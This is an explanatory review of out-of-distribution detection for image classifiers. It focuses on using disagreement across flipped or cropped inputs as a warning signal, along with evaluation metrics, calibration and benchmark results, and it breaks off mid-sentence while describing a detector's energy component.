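# Disagreement Across Input Transformations as an Out-of-Distribution Signal: Detection, Calibration and Documentation

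## What is an out-of-distribution input, and how is a detector of such inputs judged?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of answers. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which developers adjust on a large set of labelled examples until the outputs match the labels. These examples come from the training distribution, which describes how likely each kind of input is to occur and with which correct label. Tests on new examples from the same distribution measure how well the classifier handles similar inputs, but not how well it handles inputs from elsewhere. For those inputs, the classifier still returns one of its answers, often with high confidence.

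Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to identify such inputs during use, so that a person can examine them or the system can decline to answer. Some detectors compare a model's answers to several slightly altered versions of one input and treat disagreement as a warning. Others use the model's confidence or its internal activations. Researchers judge them all with the same few measures.

### A new camera and an unknown disease

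Suppose a classifier is trained on skin images taken through a dermoscope, the magnifying instrument that dermatologists hold against the skin, to choose among four diagnoses: melanoma, ordinary mole, basal cell carcinoma and benign keratosis. If a clinic then sends it smartphone pictures of the same four kinds of lesion, the inputs differ in colour, focus and lighting, but the possible answers and their meaning stay the same. This is called covariate shift. Semantic shift occurs when a patient has a disease that is not on the list, so every answer available to the classifier is wrong.

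Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define the two shifts using probabilities, where $X$ is the input and $C$ is its correct label. Covariate shift changes $P(X)$ but not $P(C \mid X)$, and semantic shift changes $P(C \mid X)$ but not $P(X)$. This definition of semantic shift is idealised, since photographs of a new disease will usually look different as well. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines semantic shift more loosely, as the appearance of classes absent from training, which fits the skin example better. Many benchmarks mix the two shifts. Wang and colleagues point out that when a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of mostly object photographs, is tested on photographs of places, both the content and the style of the images change.

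Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, trained a classifier much like the one above on two collections, HAM10000 and Derm7pt, and tested it on smartphone photographs from Brazil. Its macro-F1, an average over the four diagnoses that penalises both missed cases and wrong calls, fell from 74.3% to 54.9%. This drop cannot be attributed to the camera alone, because the patients were also different and "benign keratosis" covered a narrower group of lesions in the Brazilian data than in HAM10000. For the unknown-disease case, the same team used Stanford photographs of diagnoses outside the four classes, which their OOD score separated only to a limited degree.

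An earlier experiment comes closer to isolating semantic shift. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained a classifier to tell melanomas from moles and then gave it two other conditions, actinic keratosis and seborrheic keratosis, with all the images drawn from one public archive. The classifier was less confident on the new conditions than on moles, but no less confident than on melanomas, so a rule that referred low-confidence images to a doctor would have handled the unknown diseases much like a known cancer.

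### Out of which distribution?

An input is OOD only relative to a chosen reference distribution, whose inputs count as in-distribution (ID). For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard benchmarks, are collections of small colour photographs with different lists of objects. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used suite of tests, treats CIFAR-100 images as OOD for a model trained on CIFAR-10, and vice versa.

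Zhang and colleagues found that earlier work had not defined "out-of-distribution" (OOD), and they proposed a definition. A distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if, for any fraction below 1, some set of input-label pairs contains that fraction of its probability and almost none of the reference's. For example, a picture of a car is OOD for a set of labelled animals because a car picture labelled "car" has no probability there.

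Read literally, the definition might also cover the smartphone pictures, since a dermoscope would hardly ever produce them. Yet Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted images as in-distribution because their labels are still on the list, and a good system should recognise a dog even in a blurry picture. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks. They argue that medical training data are scarce, so a model may well fail on a new device, and detecting the new device can then be more useful than trying to make the model handle it. In their brain-scan benchmark, they held back every scan of one type from a particular scanner model to test whether detectors could tell those scans apart from the rest.

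If a detector flags a smartphone photograph of a melanoma, that is an error under the first view and a success under the second. Anyone reporting a detector's performance therefore needs to name the reference data and the shift that the detector is supposed to catch.

A detector's results also depend on how far the OOD data lie from the training data. Benchmarks sort OOD sets into "near" and "far". For CIFAR-10, the near group consists of photographs of other objects, while the far group includes handwritten digits, house numbers and textures, which are much easier to detect. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues assigned the groups by how well existing detectors did on each set, labelling the harder sets "near".

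### Score, threshold and two kinds of error

A detector gives each input $x$ a score $S(x)$, which is higher for less familiar inputs, and flags the input as OOD when $S(x)$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$. A false alarm is an ID input that the detector flags, such as an ordinary mole sent to a specialist unnecessarily. A miss is an OOD input that the detector does not flag. In the skin example, the system then gives the unknown disease one of four wrong labels. The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs flagged, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs not flagged. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate.

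Plain accuracy is a poor summary of the two. If one photograph in a hundred shows an unknown disease, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves through all its values. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input:

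$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{\text{OOD}}) > S(x_{\text{ID}})\big)$$

The AUROC is 50% for a score that carries no information and 100% for a perfect one. Because it covers every threshold, it does not measure how well a detector performs at the one threshold a clinic would use.

### The oldest baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set the pattern for this kind of evaluation, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with the term "out-of-distribution detection". Their method needs nothing beyond the classifier's ordinary output. The network produces a raw number $z_k$ for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive values that add up to one:

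$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these values is the maximum softmax probability. A low maximum counts as evidence that the input is OOD.

How well this worked depended heavily on the data. The AUROC was 95% with CIFAR-10 as the reference and photographs of scenes as the OOD set. It was 61% for a program that labelled parts of speech and was trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, then given weblogs. Hendrycks and Gimpel described the weblogs as unusually close to the training data.

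A score can rank inputs usefully even when it is misleading as a probability. In their experiments, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, although noise contains no digit. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 90%, because real digits mostly scored even higher.

The baseline, maximum softmax probability, is still in use. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) compared 15 existing detectors with their own, which combines three scores, one of them the disagreement between an image and its flipped and cropped versions. With ImageNet as the reference and unaltered photographs from other collections as the OOD data, the baseline averaged about 82% AUROC over four networks. After ten years of work, the best detector was only about five points better, at 87%, and TriScore reached just under 83%.

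### Two figures called FPR95

Many papers also report a result at a single threshold, called FPR95, FPR@95 or "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". Which group counts as positive is unclear from the name and varies between papers.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which introduced the detector ODIN, treat ID images as positive. They choose the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images and report the share of OOD images that it also accepts. This share is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%. They report that ODIN cut the miss rate from 34.7% to 4.3% on one pair of datasets.

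According to Gursoy and Mansard, OpenOOD's evaluation code treats OOD images as the positive class. It finds the threshold that detects 95% of them and reports the false-alarm rate, which is the share of ID images flagged as OOD at that threshold.

The same scores can give very different results. Suppose a detector scores 20 photographs of the four known diagnoses and 20 of an unknown disease:

| Score | Known diagnoses (ID) | Unknown disease (OOD) |
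|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 7 | 0 |
| 70 | 1 | 0 |
| 80 | 0 | 18 |

To accept 19 of the 20 ID images, the threshold must be above 30 and no higher than 70. Two OOD images, with scores of 5 and 20, also pass, so FPR95 in the ODIN sense is 10%. To catch 19 of the 20 OOD images, the threshold must drop to 20. Eight ID images score above that, so FPR95 in the OpenOOD sense is 40%. The AUROC is 93% whichever group is called positive, because the OOD image has the higher score in 372 of the 400 possible pairs.

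Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, noticed that papers on OOD detection cite one another while switching between the two conventions without explanation. Gutbrod and colleagues later mixed them in a single paper, declaring OOD images to be the positive class but describing FPR@95 as the rate when 95% of the ID data is correctly classified, which treats ID data as the positive class.

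The ODIN sense is closer to the situation of someone running a detector. A clinic has plenty of ordinary images from which to set a threshold, but it has no images of diseases it has yet to encounter, so it cannot find the threshold at which the detector catches 95% of them. Gursoy and Mansard therefore recommend setting the deployment threshold at the score that 95% of held-out ID images stay below.

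Neither convention accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. In the example, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images wrongly flags the other 5% and misses 10% of OOD images. If 10 out of 1,000 photographs show the unknown disease, the detector catches 9 of them and raises about 50 false alarms.

### Three meanings of "calibration"

The word "calibration" turns up throughout this literature for three different operations.

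In the oldest sense of the term, a classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Young and colleagues calibrated their melanoma classifier on one set of images and then tested it on photographs from a Veterans Affairs teledermatology service. Its stated confidence implied an accuracy of 90.7%, but its actual accuracy was 77.2%. A classifier cannot be calibrated in this sense on diseases outside its list, because every available label is wrong and any confidence is therefore too high.

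Calibration can also mean putting scores on a common scale. TriScore's three components come in different units, so Gursoy and Mansard subtract from each its average on ID images and divide by its standard deviation on those images. A value of 2 then means that the component is two standard deviations above its ID average, but it doesn't give the probability that the input is OOD. Rescaling a single score this way changes neither the ranking of inputs nor the AUROC. It helps only when several scores are added together.

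Calibrating a threshold means choosing it to produce a desired false-alarm rate on a calibration set of held-out ordinary inputs. *CAMEO* (2026), a framework for diagnosing skin conditions, scores each image by its similarity to the HAM10000 training images. A low score suggests that an image is out-of-distribution, so the threshold is the 5th percentile of the scores on held-out HAM10000 images, a similarity of 0.9426, and about 95% of those images pass. Conformal p-values, which rank a new score among the calibration scores, serve the same purpose with a formal guarantee.

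A system can be calibrated in one of these senses and not in the others. Shakir and colleagues keep these operations separate by reserving one tenth of their training-source data for adjusting probabilities and a different tenth for fitting decision thresholds. A model card is a structured document that describes what a model is for, how it was tested and where it fails. If the card uses only the word "calibrated", a reader cannot tell which operation the developer carried out.

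## Why would answers change more on unfamiliar inputs, and how is the change measured?

A disagreement score compares a model's output for an input with its outputs for transformed versions of that input. A transformation, such as mirroring a photograph or trimming its edges, should leave the correct answer unchanged. If a classifier returns "melanoma" for a photograph and "mole" for its mirror image, at least one of the answers is wrong. Treating such disagreement as a sign of an out-of-distribution input assumes that answers change more on inputs unlike the training data.

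### Learned and built-in invariance

A model is invariant to a transformation if transforming the input leaves its output unchanged. Developers can build invariance into the architecture. A group convolutional network, for example, reuses the same weights for every rotated version of a pattern. More often, they use data augmentation, adding flipped, rotated or cropped copies of the training images under their original labels.

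*iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) uses the difference between built-in and learned invariance to detect OOD inputs. Built-in invariance holds mathematically for every input, but invariance learned through augmentation is not guaranteed and is more likely to hold on data that resemble the training set. *iDECODe* therefore treats a departure from the learned behaviour as evidence that an input is OOD.

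Augmentation leaves this gap because training only lowers the average error over the transformed training examples, and a network can achieve a low average error without being invariant in general (*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, 2020). In that paper's experiments, the outputs of augmented networks varied little when images from the training distribution were rotated. On OOD images, the amount of variation differed significantly more between training runs with different random seeds. Two models that differ only in their random seed may therefore show different amounts of disagreement across transformations of the same unfamiliar input.

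*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) used CIFAR-10 to test whether augmentation teaches a network to tolerate small shifts of any image, or only of images that look like the training images. Invariance increased mainly for images prepared in the same way as the training images, with no sign that the network had learned a general notion of translation.

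The evidence is less clear on how fast learned invariance fades. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) moved networks from transformed handwritten digits to transformed pictures of clothing and found that invariance learned from augmentation deteriorated rapidly, even under slight drift. In *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022), networks trained on digits kept some of their rotation invariance on other datasets. Networks with rotation built in were more invariant than augmented networks, but this difference was small compared with the gap between augmented networks and networks with random weights. If networks typically keep some invariance on new datasets, as in the 2022 paper, disagreement will be a weak signal for many unfamiliar inputs.

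The signal also depends on how the developer trained the model. In the digits-to-clothing experiment, networks trained with an explicit penalty for changing their output stayed nearly invariant even under substantial drift. Such training helps robustness but removes some of the disagreement a detector would use.

### A toy model

A small calculation shows what the argument needs. Let $m$ be the gap between the two highest raw outputs for the original input. Suppose that a transformation adds normally distributed noise to this gap, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The answer flips if the noise pushes the gap below zero, which has probability

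$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The better the invariance holds for an input, the smaller $s$ is. The argument from training amounts to the claim that $s$ is usually larger for unfamiliar inputs.

| Input | Gap $m$ | Noise $s$ | $m/s$ | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.1% |
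| Familiar but ambiguous | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 31% |
| Unfamiliar, same gap as the clear one | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16% |
| Unfamiliar, large gap | 12 | 3 | 4 | 0.003% |

With two classes, softmax confidence depends only on the gap $m$. The clear familiar input and the unfamiliar one with the same gap of 3 therefore both get a confidence of 95%, although the unfamiliar one is more than a hundred times as likely to flip. If $s$ were the same for every input, the chance of a flip would rank inputs exactly as confidence does, and the extra model runs would add no information.

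*Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2018) shows two photographs that differ in $s$. Both come from STL-10, a collection of object images, and both received a top probability close to 1. Under five transformations, the classifier's output changed little for the image it classified correctly but was inconsistent for the one it got wrong.

Ambiguous familiar inputs can cause false alarms. The model's answer flips because two known classes are nearly tied, which doesn't indicate whether the input is OOD. Bahat and Shakhnarovich designed their method mainly to find classification errors, and for that purpose it should flag difficult ID images.

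The disagreement signal misses an unfamiliar input with a large gap, because even with three times the noise, its answer is less likely to flip than that of the clear familiar input. Networks do give such confident outputs, as the digit classifier did for random noise.

Using several transformations reveals more than using one. If the effects of five transformations were independent, the chance of at least one flip would be 0.7% for the clear familiar input and 58% for the unfamiliar input with the same gap. In practice the effects overlap, but Bahat and Shakhnarovich found that many of the correlations between their five transformations were low.

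The method cannot work if the classifier is built to be invariant to the transformation. For example, if a developer averages a classifier's outputs over each image and its mirror image, mirroring the input only swaps the two terms of the average. The output stays the same, so the disagreement is zero for every input, familiar or not.

### Measures of disagreement

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) separates disagreement scores from test-time augmentation, an older practice in which a system averages its predictions over several transformed versions to improve accuracy. Averaging can hide disagreement. Take a classifier with three classes that gives these outputs:

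- original image: (0.70, 0.20, 0.10)
- flipped image: (0.60, 0.30, 0.10)
- cropped image: (0.25, 0.65, 0.10)

The average is about (0.52, 0.38, 0.10), which still favours the first class. Three versions that all gave this output would have the same average even though they agree perfectly, so a disagreement score has to compare the separate outputs. The common ways of doing this differ in how much of each output they use.

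**Label flip rate.** The simplest score is the share of the $n$ transformed versions whose top class $\hat{y}$ differs from that of the original:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(t_i(x)) \neq \hat{y}(x)\big]$$

In the example, the crop changes the top class and the flip does not, so the rate is 0.5. Computing this rate requires only the model's answers, so it can be used when a provider does not disclose probabilities. But the rate ignores every change that does not alter the top class, and with two transformations it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

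This coarseness makes it hard to set a threshold. If more than 5% of OOD images keep their label under every transformation, a threshold that catches 95% of OOD images has to be zero, which flags every ordinary image too. Gursoy and Mansard tested a label-change score of this kind and measured a false-alarm rate of 100% at that setting.

**Variance of entropy.** Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes:

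$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The three outputs above have entropies of 0.802, 0.898 and 0.857, with a variance of about 0.0016. This variance captures changes in confidence even when the label stays the same, but not which classes the probability moves between. In the example, the flip changes the entropy more than the crop does, although only the crop changes the answer. If the crop had changed the output from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.20, 0.70, 0.10), the entropy would have stayed the same.

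**Kullback-Leibler divergence.** A divergence compares two outputs class by class. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from output $p$ to output $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is zero only when the two outputs are identical. It is 0.027 from the original to the flipped output and 0.485 from the original to the cropped output. The order matters, since the divergence from the cropped output to the original is 0.509. The divergence is infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to a class that has nonzero probability under $p$.

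**Jensen-Shannon divergence.** The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each output with their average $r = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, r)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same whichever output comes first and, in natural logarithms, never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. For the cropped output, the average with the original is (0.475, 0.425, 0.10), and the two KL terms are 0.121 and 0.116. The divergence is half their sum, or 0.118. The same calculation gives 0.007 for the flipped output. TriScore's consistency component is the mean of the two divergences, here 0.063.

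| Measure | Flipped | Cropped | Score for the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class changed | no | yes | 0.5 |
| Entropy (original: 0.802) | 0.898 | 0.857 | variance 0.0016 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0.027 | 0.485 | mean 0.256 |
| JS divergence | 0.007 | 0.118 | mean 0.063 |

Measures that use more of the model's output seem to detect OOD inputs better. In Gursoy and Mansard's comparison on unaltered OOD photographs, the average AUROC was 63% for label changes, 72% for the variance of entropy and 79% for JS divergence.

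The size of a divergence also depends on the temperature, a number by which the developer divides the raw outputs before applying softmax. Gursoy and Mansard choose between 1 and 0.5. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 sharpens the probabilities and raises the JS divergence between the original and cropped outputs above from 0.118 to about 0.36, so a threshold can't be interpreted without knowing the temperature.

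A divergence can be low on a familiar input because the model has learned the invariance, but it can also be low on an unfamiliar one because both outputs are close to uniform. Kaur and colleagues describe this problem for KL divergence, which performed relatively poorly in their experiments. JS divergence has the same problem. For example, it is below 0.0001 between (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), although the top class has changed and neither output clearly favors a class. A low top probability would reveal such an input, which is a reason to combine disagreement with confidence.

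**A detector trained on all the outputs.** Bahat and Shakhnarovich avoid choosing a formula by training a second, small neural network on the outputs themselves. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the original image and on five transformed versions.
2. Sort the classes by their raw outputs for the original image, and put the outputs for the other versions in the same order.
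3. Keep only the first few classes: 5 for STL-10, 10 for CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet.
4. Feed the resulting table of numbers, 120 of them for ImageNet, to the small network, which estimates the probability that the classifier is wrong.

Sorting discards the class names but preserves the shape of each output and how it shifts. On STL-10, a threshold on the KL divergence under a single transformation found errors about as well as plain confidence did, with an AUROC of 81% for the flip. The trained detector reached 85% with all five transformations and 81% with only the outputs for the original image, so most of the gain came from the transformed versions.

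A trained detector needs examples of what it should detect, while the divergence scores do not. Labelled validation images are enough for training it to detect errors. Bahat and Shakhnarovich got worse results for OOD inputs when they trained the detector on familiar images alone, so they added images from another unfamiliar source.

### When the correct output changes too

For some tasks, the output ought to change along with the input. A segmentation model marks which pixels of an image belong to an object, so mirroring the image should mirror the marked region. This property is called equivariance. A model $f$ is equivariant to a transformation $g$ if there is a matching change $g'$ to the output such that

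$$f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$$

Invariance is the special case in which $g'$ does nothing. The equivariance error is the distance, under some chosen measure $L$, between the output the model gives for the transformed input and the output it should have given:

$$E(x; g) = L\big[f(g(x)),\; g'(f(x))\big]$$

Comparing the two segmentation maps pixel by pixel without this correction would count correct behaviour as disagreement. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) makes the correction in the other direction, undoing the transformation on the model's output before computing the variance of the predictions at each pixel. The resulting map shows where the predictions are unstable, which could direct a doctor to one doubtful blood vessel in an otherwise clear scan.

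Kaur and colleagues use equivariance error as the score in a conformal test, which turns it into a p-value with a bounded false-alarm rate.

A larger error does not always mean a less familiar input. *GEPC* (2026) measures how far diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, depart from equivariance. The raw gap was larger on the ID data for some pairs of datasets and larger on the OOD data for others, so the paper's diagnostic reports the higher of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. That figure shows whether the gap separates the two datasets, but someone running a detector on unknown inputs would also need to know whether to flag large or small gaps.

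### Predicting the transformation

In *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) instead trained a network to recognise which transformation had been applied to an image. Their 72 transformations combine an optional mirroring, nine shifts (including no shift) and four rotations. The training images need no class labels, because the code that transforms each image also records the correct answer. The method suits cases where all the training data belong to one class, such as dogs.

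At test time, the method applies all 72 transformations to the new image and checks how well the network identifies them. The simple version of the score averages the probability that the network gives to the correct transformation:

$$\hat{n}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \big[y(t_j(x))\big]_j$$

Here $k$ is 72 and $y(t_j(x))$ is the network's output for the $j$-th transformed version. A low average suggests that the image is unlike the training images. The full version, which works slightly better, fits a probability distribution to the outputs on training images and measures how well the new outputs match it.

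This method needs a transformation that visibly changes the image. Golan and El-Yaniv showed this with handwritten digits. When 8 was the normal digit, 3 the anomaly and mirroring the only transformation, the AUROC was just 65%, because an 8 looks much the same in a mirror and the network had little to learn. The AUROC was 96% when 3 was the normal digit and 8 the anomaly. It was 92% when 8 was the normal digit again but the transformation was a seven-pixel shift instead of mirroring.

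Kaur and colleagues treat transformation prediction as a special form of equivariance in which the correct output is the transformation itself. All their image experiments use transformation prediction, with a separately trained network. Only their audio experiments compare a classifier's own outputs before and after a transformation. The image results therefore provide little evidence of how well disagreement between an ordinary classifier's outputs would work as an out-of-distribution signal. A separate network also cannot be used to tell whether the deployed classifier is itself unstable on an input.

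### Steps along the gradient

ODIN, from Liang and colleagues, also alters the input, but in a very different way. It computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which small pixel changes would most increase the model's top probability $S$, and moves every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x)\big)$$

A flip is the same operation for every image and produces an image a camera could have taken. ODIN's change is specific to each image and model, and computing it requires access to the model's internals. ODIN also uses the top probability after the change as its score, rather than comparing outputs, and flags the image if that probability is low.

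The expected effect is also the opposite, since in ODIN a strong reaction to the change is a sign of a familiar input. To a first approximation, the step raises the logarithm of the top probability by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for ID images, so their top probability rises more. This is consistent with the argument from training, because a network can be stable under flips, which its training covered, and still react strongly to a change designed to raise its confidence.

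TriScore's boundary component uses a gradient to estimate something close to the ratio $m/s$ in the toy model. It takes the gap $\Delta$ between the highest raw output and the average of the next four, together with the gradient of that gap with respect to the network's late internal features. The ratio

$$d = \frac{|\Delta|}{\lVert \nabla_h \Delta \rVert}$$

estimates how far those features $h$ would have to move before the gap closed. With a gap of 4, the distance is 2 if the gradient has length 2, and only 0.5 if it has length 8. TriScore averages a score based on this distance over the original, flipped and cropped images, but does not compare them with one another. Gursoy and Mansard report that on ordinary images the component largely tracks softmax confidence and picks out difficult examples.

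### Features and explanations

A model's internal activations can change even when its answer does not, so one can measure the distance between the activations for an image and for its transformed version. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* measures rotation invariance both in these activations and in the softmax outputs. Raw distances depend on how large the activations are, so the paper divides them by a typical value, which it took from the OOD data in its OOD experiments. A deployed detector would have to take this value from ID data.

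Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input, or each internal feature, contributes to the output. *GAIA* (2023) detects OOD images from the gradients used to produce such explanations. One of its two scores counts the internal features that have a non-zero gradient for the predicted class, because OOD images tend to produce far fewer zeros than ID images. GAIA computes this score from a single, unaltered image, so it measures how unusual an explanation is without testing whether the explanation is stable under transformation.

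Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, do measure stability. They add very small noise to an input $x$, keep only the noisy versions $x'$ for which the predicted label stays the same, and compare the explanations $e_x$ and $e_{x'}$. Their relative input stability is

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert (e_x - e_{x'})/e_x \right\rVert}{\max\left(\left\lVert (x - x')/x \right\rVert,\; \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

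The formula divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable explanation. Two variants divide instead by the change in the model's internal activations or in its raw outputs. These matter because Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which some noisy versions keep their label while their activations move close to those of the other class.

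This measure is meant for comparing explanation methods. Agarwal and colleagues applied it to tabular data on credit, bail and income, and did not test it as an OOD detector. So neither work shows that a change in explanation under a flip or a crop indicates an OOD image.

| Work | Change to the input | What the score uses |
|---|---|---|
| Bahat and Shakhnarovich | flip, blur, greyscale, contrast, gamma | differences between outputs |
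| Gursoy and Mansard (consistency component) | flip, crop | JS divergence between outputs |
| *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* | flips, rotations | variance at each pixel |
| Golan and El-Yaniv | flips, shifts, rotations | prediction of the transformation |
| Kaur and colleagues (images) | rotations, scaling, distortion | error in the predicted transformation |
| Liang and colleagues | step along the gradient | top probability after the step |
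| *GAIA* | none | gradients behind one explanation |
| Agarwal and colleagues | tiny noise | change in the explanation |

### Choosing transformations

The transformation must preserve the correct answer, and whether it does depends on the task. Mirroring a photograph of a cat doesn't change the correct label, but mirroring a "b" makes it look like a "d". Gursoy and Mansard consider flips and mild crops usually safe for natural photographs, but warn against them for digits, readable text and classes defined by orientation. In the skin example, a flip is safe because a lesion's orientation doesn't affect the diagnosis. Converting the picture to greyscale is riskier because colour helps to tell lesions apart.

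The model must also tolerate the transformation on ordinary inputs. If a classifier has never learned to handle upside-down photographs, rotating them will cause disagreement on familiar and unfamiliar images alike. The list of augmentations used in training is only a rough guide to this tolerance. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) found that networks acquire most of their invariance from variation already present in the data, regardless of augmentation, except for invariance to shifts of position. Measuring disagreement on held-out ID images is safer. High disagreement there means the transformation is unsuitable, while disagreement of exactly zero may mean the invariance is built into the model.

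Some transformations introduce artefacts. Rotating an image by 10 degrees, for example, leaves empty corners and requires computing new pixel values from neighbouring ones. The segmentation study avoids these artefacts by using only the original image, two flips, and rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which rearrange the pixels without changing their values.

The strength of the transformation also matters. Bahat and Shakhnarovich kept their changes mild, with a three-pixel blur, contrast raised by a factor of 1.3 and a slight gamma correction, which alters brightness unevenly. Golan and El-Yaniv abandoned blurring, sharpening and gamma correction because they made results worse, and suspected that such operations remove important features. The two findings are compatible because the methods need transformations with different properties.

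More transformations often help, but not always. Kaur and colleagues found that AUROC rose as they increased the number of randomly chosen transformations per image from 1 to 20. When Gursoy and Mansard added a brightness change to the flip and crop, TriScore detected adversarial images (those altered to fool the classifier) slightly better on one network and worse on the other three.

### The cost in extra model runs

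Each transformed version of an input needs its own run of the model. Adding a flip and a crop triples the number of runs, Bahat and Shakhnarovich's five transformations require six runs per image, and Golan and El-Yaniv's method requires 72. The runs are independent, so a system with spare hardware can limit the delay by doing them in parallel, but the total computation stays the same.

TriScore also uses gradients, so each image needs three ordinary runs and three partial backward passes, in which the computer works back from the output to the late features. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark with one graphics processor, TriScore took 65 seconds, compared with 26 for maximum softmax probability and 380 for a detector that searches for the most similar training images. The consistency component adds little computation because it reuses outputs that the boundary component already needs. Used alone, it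 would need the three ordinary runs but no backward passes.

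## How well does disagreement detect unfamiliar images, and what does it miss?

Disagreement between a classifier's answers to a photograph and to flipped or cropped versions of it separates unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones better than chance. But in the largest recent comparison, disagreement alone did worse than the classifier's plain confidence. Adding it to other signals improves detection slightly, and in some tests it helps most on images altered to mislead the classifier.

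### Early results on errors and novel images

In 2018, Bahat and Shakhnarovich showed that the idea could work with a black-box classifier, which they could query without seeing its internals or retraining it. In the STL-10 error test described above, the divergence under a single flip did about as well as maximum softmax probability (an AUROC of 80.9% against 80.7%), and the detector trained on all five transformations reached 84.6%. Detectors trained with the transformations scored about 3 points higher on STL-10, 1.6 on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on ImageNet than the same kind of detector trained only on the outputs for the original image.

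The test for unfamiliar inputs mixed STL-10 images with an equal number of photographs of street numbers. Detection by confidence reached 81.8%. The paper's detector reached 82.5% when trained on familiar images alone and 89.8% when its training also included CIFAR-100 images as examples of unfamiliar inputs.

The 89.8% is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, Bahat and Shakhnarovich counted misclassified STL-10 images as novel, arguing that a working system should reject those too. The classifier was right on about 72% of familiar images, so of every 100 test images, about 14 were misclassified familiar images and 50 were street numbers. More than a fifth of the images the detector had to find were therefore not OOD. Second, they did not report the detector's performance on street numbers without the transformations, so the contribution of disagreement is unknown.

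Their experiment on unknown classes isolates the contribution of the transformations. They held back two of the ten STL-10 classes, such as cars and cats, and trained a classifier on the other eight. To get examples of novelty without using the held-back classes, they trained 28 more classifiers, one on each possible set of six of the eight classes, and treated the remaining two as unknown. Over ten held-back pairs, the average AUROC was 71.5% for confidence, 71.6% for the trained detector without transformations and 76.2% with them. The transformations helped for all ten pairs.

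But these classifiers were right on 57% of familiar images, and the familiar images they misclassified were again counted as novel. If the ten classes were equally common in the test, about 34 of every 100 images were misclassified familiar ones and 20 belonged to an unknown class. The result is therefore stronger evidence that disagreement detects errors than that it detects unknown classes.

### TriScore and its 15 rivals

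Gursoy and Mansard, who published TriScore in October 2026, ran a larger test with strong competitors. They attached the detector to four networks already trained on ImageNet: two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet), which scan an image with small filters, and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T), which relate patches of the image to one another. The OOD photographs came from five collections, two classed as "near" and three as "far". All 15 competing methods, like TriScore, work on a trained network without retraining it.

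TriScore has three components. Two of them, the JS divergence across a flip and a crop and the estimated distance to the decision boundary, appeared above. The third, called energy, condenses all the raw outputs into one number:

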